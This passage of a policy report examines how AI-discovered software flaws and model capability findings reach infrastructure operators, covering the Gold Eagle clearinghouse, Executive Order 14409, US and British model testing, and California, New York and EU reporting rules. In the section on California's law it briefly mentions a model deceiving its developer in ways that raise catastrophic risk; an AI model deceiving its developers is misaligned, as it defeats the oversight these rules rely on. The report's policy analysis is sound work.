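importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The item that came second was originally three separate projects, which the researchers merged after the scoring:

| Original project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| An organisation for sharing across industry and government, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
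| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

Having the government tell AI companies about threats ranked second, but that is almost the reverse of developers warning operators. An ISAC for AI ranked seventh in importance. Its cost-effectiveness was low because effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one was about 470, compared with about 55 for the reporting protocols. This gives some support to the view that a new centre would be hard to build or would duplicate others, although the published scores don't separate those two reasons.

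The importance scores also depend on very few people. With at most 14 raters, an average of 37.89 is possible only if three experts rated the proposed ISAC 5, four rated it 4, one rated it 3 and one rated it 2. If one of the three had chosen 4 instead, the average would have dropped to 27.89 and the ISAC would have fallen out of the top ten. The researchers acknowledge that small groups and their steep scale make the results sensitive to individual judgements, and that they recruited through professional networks. The ranking is reasonable evidence that some well-informed people want better sharing, but not that they agree on a new centre.

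### Making AI a critical sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants to go further and have the president designate AI as critical infrastructure. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* applies four criteria that CISA has proposed for such decisions. They are that a sector's assets serve a common function, that losing them would debilitate the country, that existing arrangements fail to manage the sector's risks, and that the sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

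ARI argues that AI meets all four criteria, because hospitals, banks and the armed forces increasingly depend on models from a few companies. The third criterion is the most open to dispute. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure but that an existing sector, such as information technology, might cover them. He also noted that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for their own designations.

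Designation would mostly help to protect AI companies, which could get federal threat intelligence and help with incidents, often free of charge. Operators would benefit if developers also gained a regular place in the meetings where sectors discuss shared dangers. But ARI's definition of the sector includes chip factories and data centres as well as model developers, so its members would have many concerns besides water controllers, including physical attacks like the Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centres. The government can open an AI-ISAC before it decides whether to designate AI or how to define the sector, since the Action Plan called for one when AI had no designation.

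## Government clearinghouses and mandatory reports

In July 2026, while the AI-ISAC was still a draft memo, the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. It collects reports of software flaws from many finders, checks and ranks them, and sends them to people who can act on them. The executive order that led to it also invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Flaw reports and models go through separate processes, and only the flaw reports have a planned route to operators.

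### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse. The Treasury had to consult CISA, the national cyber director at the White House, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks. The clearinghouse is meant to keep teams from scanning the same software, confirm that flaws are real, rank the repairs and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators take part voluntarily.

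A separate part of the order covers models. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of how well it can hack. The order leaves the threshold open, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for agencies to set one. The order also tells agencies to design a framework under which a developer can choose to:

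- ask whether a model it is still building qualifies;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model;
- select those partners together with the government.

The 30 days could shorten defenders' head start. If a model is ready for makers of industrial controllers on 1 March but the government takes the full 30 days first, the makers start work on 31 March, and rival developers have had another month to catch up. If the developer would have spent March on its own tests anyway, the government's access doesn't delay the makers.

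The order tells CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But the only recipients it names when it says agencies should share their assessments of models are "AI developers and researchers". A local utility might therefore get access to a model without learning what the government found when testing it.

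The Congressional Research Service points out that the voluntary framework will leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if the threshold covers too few models, or if 30 days is too short to identify the risks. It also notes that the Treasury didn't specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### How a flaw passes through Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle opened on 14 July. It is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the government had not yet said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. CISA described the process in more detail in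 August.

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in the software of a pump controller, and its developer reports the flaw to Gold Eagle:

1. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it.
2. If the report qualifies for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, an online platform where the finder, the controller's maker and a case coordinator can work in private. This step comes from Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.
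3. Engineers from government and industry decide how urgent the flaw is and help with the fix.
4. Gold Eagle sends the confirmed information to software makers, federal agencies and operators, so that they can install the patch or protect the controller in some other way.

CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon, had hosted VINCE since 2020 with CISA's sponsorship. In September CISA took over the work with a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, people can still contact Carnegie Mellon, but since 17 November any report to CISA has had to go through VINCE-NT. Gold Eagle's cases presumably go through VINCE-NT too.

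Distribution, the last step, was the least finished at launch. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle was already taking in and checking flaws, but that its administrators were still creating a system to distribute them without leaks. The White House (2026) did not say in its announcement how many flaws had been received or fixed, and the government doesn't appear to have published a count since. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Gold Eagle has helped any operators.

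Gold Eagle handles software flaws, not capability findings, and such a system is hard to use for anything else. Carnegie Mellon's form, for example, asks for a product's full name and version, a technical description of the flaw and the conditions an attacker would need. A developer that knows only that its model is good at taking over controllers could fill in little of it. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces Gold Eagle to the order's section on the clearinghouse, which doesn't mention tests of models. Threat data doesn't belong in Gold Eagle either, because companies should report active attacks through the existing incident channels, as *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains.

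### What a clearinghouse could add

The most obvious benefit of a clearinghouse is that it removes duplicate reports. Suppose five companies run similar models on the same free software and each finds the same 100 flaws. The volunteers who maintain the software get 500 reports and have to read them all to find the 400 repeats. If all five companies report through the clearinghouse, the volunteers get 100. If only three do, the volunteers get 300, because the other two companies still send 100 each.

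Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a well-run clearinghouse would "convert AI noise into defensive signal". But she warned that researchers outside it would keep scanning whatever they wanted and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought a more realistic goal was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

Experts disagree about how much the checking is worth. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, called concern about false reports "probably a bit outdated", because people have got better at using these models. Maintainers of projects that have received many weak reports, such as curl, might disagree.

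The strongest argument for Gold Eagle is that it could tell operators which flaws to deal with first. A water utility might receive 40 patches in a month and have time to install two at its next shutdown. The government may know from intelligence that a hostile state is exploiting one of the flaws those patches fix, something the utility can't find out for itself. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, thinks this kind of context could especially help small operators, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

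Operators also need advice for the time before a patch exists. In March the security firm Mandiant reported that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. During that week, a government agency could tell every sector at once how to protect the controller without a patch.

### The objections to Gold Eagle

The Treasury's role drew the most criticism. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, and the Treasury is their lead agency. But Cybersecurity Dive quotes Moussouris as saying that researchers and software makers have built decades of trust with CERT/CC, while the Treasury lacks those relationships and isn't responsible for vulnerability coordination. The order's section on the clearinghouse also doesn't name the Environmental Protection Agency or the Department of Health and Human Services, the lead agencies for water and hospitals.

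Banks have their own reason to hesitate before reporting flaws in their systems to the Treasury, since it includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer who warned that such reports could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Power companies have had similar worries about E-ISAC, which at least has written rules separating it from enforcement.

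**Analysts are scarce.** Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC couldn't afford enough analysts, and the article warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. Anthropic alone has reported roughly 5,000 flaws. If each needed four hours of an analyst's time, they would take about 20,000 hours, or more than a year's work for ten people. Automation can reduce this, and most finders will still report directly to the software's maker. But since September, CISA has been responsible for the casework, and it has lost about a third of its staff.

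The database is a target for spies because breaking into it could give them unfixed flaws from many companies at once. If 20 new flaws arrive each day, the database holds 1,800 unfixed flaws when fixes take 90 days on average, but only 600 when they take 30. Hiring more analysts would shorten that time and so make the database safer, as long as makers can keep up with the fixes.

**Private groups already do similar work.** IBM and Red Hat have launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites, and Chainguard has Athena. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, which sells AI tools for securing code, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing a great job and that the government should rebuild CISA instead of creating another body. Chainguard's Lorenc hoped the projects could agree on whom to tell and in what order. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts, but a small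 maintainer could still hear about the same bug from several projects.

*Gold Eagle*, from Moussouris's firm Luta Security, argues more broadly that the government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling flaws. Even when a clearinghouse reports a flaw, a utility has to install the patch itself, and it can't do that reliably without a list of its own equipment.

### Who receives capability findings

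Developers take capability findings mainly to two government testing bodies. The one in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under 2024 agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't require public reports on the tests and didn't cover every frontier developer.

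Order 14409 gives most of the work on hacking to agencies other than CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA set up the classified tests, while the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only consulted. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, doubts that CISA has the capacity for this, since the agency has lost nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA has more technical staff, but most small utilities have nobody cleared to read a classified result.

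No public rule requires any of these bodies to warn operators. CAISI could tell CISA about a finding, and CISA could tell the water sector's centre, but each would have to choose to. In May an industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom at CISA to share threat information with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). If large companies struggle to find the right contact, a warning could easily stop at an office that has no instructions to pass it on.

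### The British route

In Britain, a capability finding reaches defenders in fewer steps. AISI tests a model and publishes the result, and the NCSC turns it into public advice. For Zero Energy, the result and the advice came out on the same day, and a hospital could read both without joining a sharing centre, applying for access or holding a security clearance.

The NCSC can also send more specific warnings through its free Early Warning service, which alerts British organisations to signs of attack or exposed weaknesses at the internet addresses they register. The Heartbleed experiment suggests that people respond to warnings that identify a particular machine. If AISI found that a model could take over a certain type of controller, the NCSC could look for exposed controllers of that type among its registered users and write to their owners. CISA has offered a similar free scan to American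 operators.

Britain has an easier job, however, because England and Wales have fewer than 20 large regional water companies, while the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them tiny. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign computers, so a software maker might worry about reporting an unfixed flaw to it.

The two countries cooperate on software flaws. In July, the NCSC joined CISA, the NSA and agencies from the Netherlands and Japan in publishing guidance on disclosure, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. But most of the British advice that followed AISI's tests was public, so attackers could read it on the same day as operators.

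### Laws that make developers report

A voluntary channel works only when a developer wants to use it. Governments have tried to require reports, but these nearly always go to a government office, usually after something has gone wrong.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who gets it | Do operators see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Training, or planning to train, a very large model | Commerce Department | No provision |
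| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident"; also regular summaries of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only the summaries that developers publish |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident, defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to tell them |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Putting a high-risk general-purpose model on the market, or a serious incident | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Only what developers publish |

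The 2023 order came closest to requiring companies to report capability findings. President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They had to give the Commerce Department the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that several tasks in Order 14409 resemble those in the 2023 order. However, Order 14409 does not restore the reporting requirement.

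**California's law** mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm. These include death or injury caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises such a risk. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. A test in which a model takes over a water controller does not qualify as an incident, and an attack that cuts off a town's water for a day without injuring anyone probably doesn't either.

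The finding might still appear in the risk summary that a large developer must publish when it releases a model. A utility could read the summary, but by then the model would be on sale. Large developers must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the state could learn of the finding earlier. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests and lets the office pass them to other parts of government, but doesn't require it to warn utilities.

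This is a missed opportunity, because the same office leads California's cybersecurity centre, which helps protect the state's infrastructure. In August the governor also announced a programme to help find flaws in state systems and critical infrastructure and respond to attacks on them, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. California therefore has an office that receives the reports and staff who work with operators, and the legislature would only need to connect them.

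**New York's law** sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The reports go to a department that supervises banks and insurers and already advises them on frontier AI, so a bank in New York might benefit sooner than a hospital would.

**The European code** gets closer to an early warning. It is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A developer that signs it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, including test results, before putting the model on the market. The code also has the shortest deadline for infrastructure incidents, giving the developer two days to make an initial report if a model is involved in a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. But a one-day water shutdown might not count as irreversible, and the code doesn't require the AI Office to pass a capability finding to a grid company.

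Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, does get warnings to operators. Since 11 September 2026 it has required makers of digital products to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The maker must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. An AI law could copy the duty to tell users, but a test result would have to trigger it, because a capability finding is most useful before anyone has been attacked.

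### The task force and the proposed fusion centre

In October 2026 the US government began to reorganise its work on AI again. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with operators, AI companies and civil society groups. The task force is supposed to talk both to the companies that make findings and to the organisations that need them. But it does not include CISA, the agency with the most experience of working with operators.

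Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. He will also run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a new director for it, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. This could help, because one person can connect intelligence about attackers with what developers know about their models. It also leaves operators depending on an official with three jobs, whose main agency is used to keeping secrets.

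CISA's future is unclear. The president has nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, to lead it, and the Senate scheduled a hearing for 19 November. *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has also cut back its help to operators. A week later the White House announced a coordinated effort across the government that includes modernising federal systems (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Safer federal systems would be welcome, but they won't help a water utility decide what to do with its controllers.

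In July, Rebecca Hersman proposed a dedicated centre on AI threats that would bring the information together in one place. Such a body is often called a fusion centre because its analysts combine information from several sources instead of just forwarding it. Suppose a developer knows that its model can take over a type of controller, an intelligence agency knows that a foreign group has been looking for that controller, and the water sector's centre knows that 300 utilities use it. They would need to combine these facts to write a very useful warning, one that tells the 300 utilities to disconnect a particular device this week and explains why it is urgent.

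American experience with fusion centres is discouraging. States and cities set up dozens of them after the attacks of September 2001 to combine intelligence about terrorism. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined 610 reports from these centres, covering 13 months, and found that the Department of Homeland Security had never published nearly a third of them, often because they contained nothing useful. A clearinghouse for AI findings would start with better material, since test results are more specific than most tips about suspicious people, but it would still need analysts who can judge which reports aren't worth sending.

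### How the government route does on the six tests

| Test | Gold Eagle | Government testing of models | Mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches those who can act | Software makers; operators if the last step works | Developers; everyone if the government publishes | Mainly government offices |
| Keeps secrets | Depends on one large database | Better when only a few testers see the details | Depends on each office's rules |
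| Survives free riding | Not if finders stay away | Not if developers decline | Yes, for companies the law covers |
| Earns trust | Unproven | Better where results are public | Developers must report whether or not they trust the office |
| Fits liability law | Partly | Only partly in the United States | Varies, and a report may become evidence |
| Fits antitrust law | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |

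The government's great advantage is that it can require companies to report and fine those that never do, whereas a sharing centre can only exclude them. Gold Eagle is voluntary, so it lacks this advantage. A law could also require the office that receives the reports to warn operators within a set number of days, which none of the AI rules above does.

Developers find it harder to trust a government that can block the products it tests. Order 14409 says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days later the White House imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5. A developer deciding whether to show the NSA its next model will take this into account, and its lawyers may advise it to share no more than the law requires.

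The antitrust risk is low as long as each developer deals with the government separately.

Liability is the most urgent problem for Gold Eagle. Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report flaws voluntarily. Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 Act, and a senior official told The Record at the launch that unless Congress renewed the Act, Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress has so far agreed only to temporary extensions.
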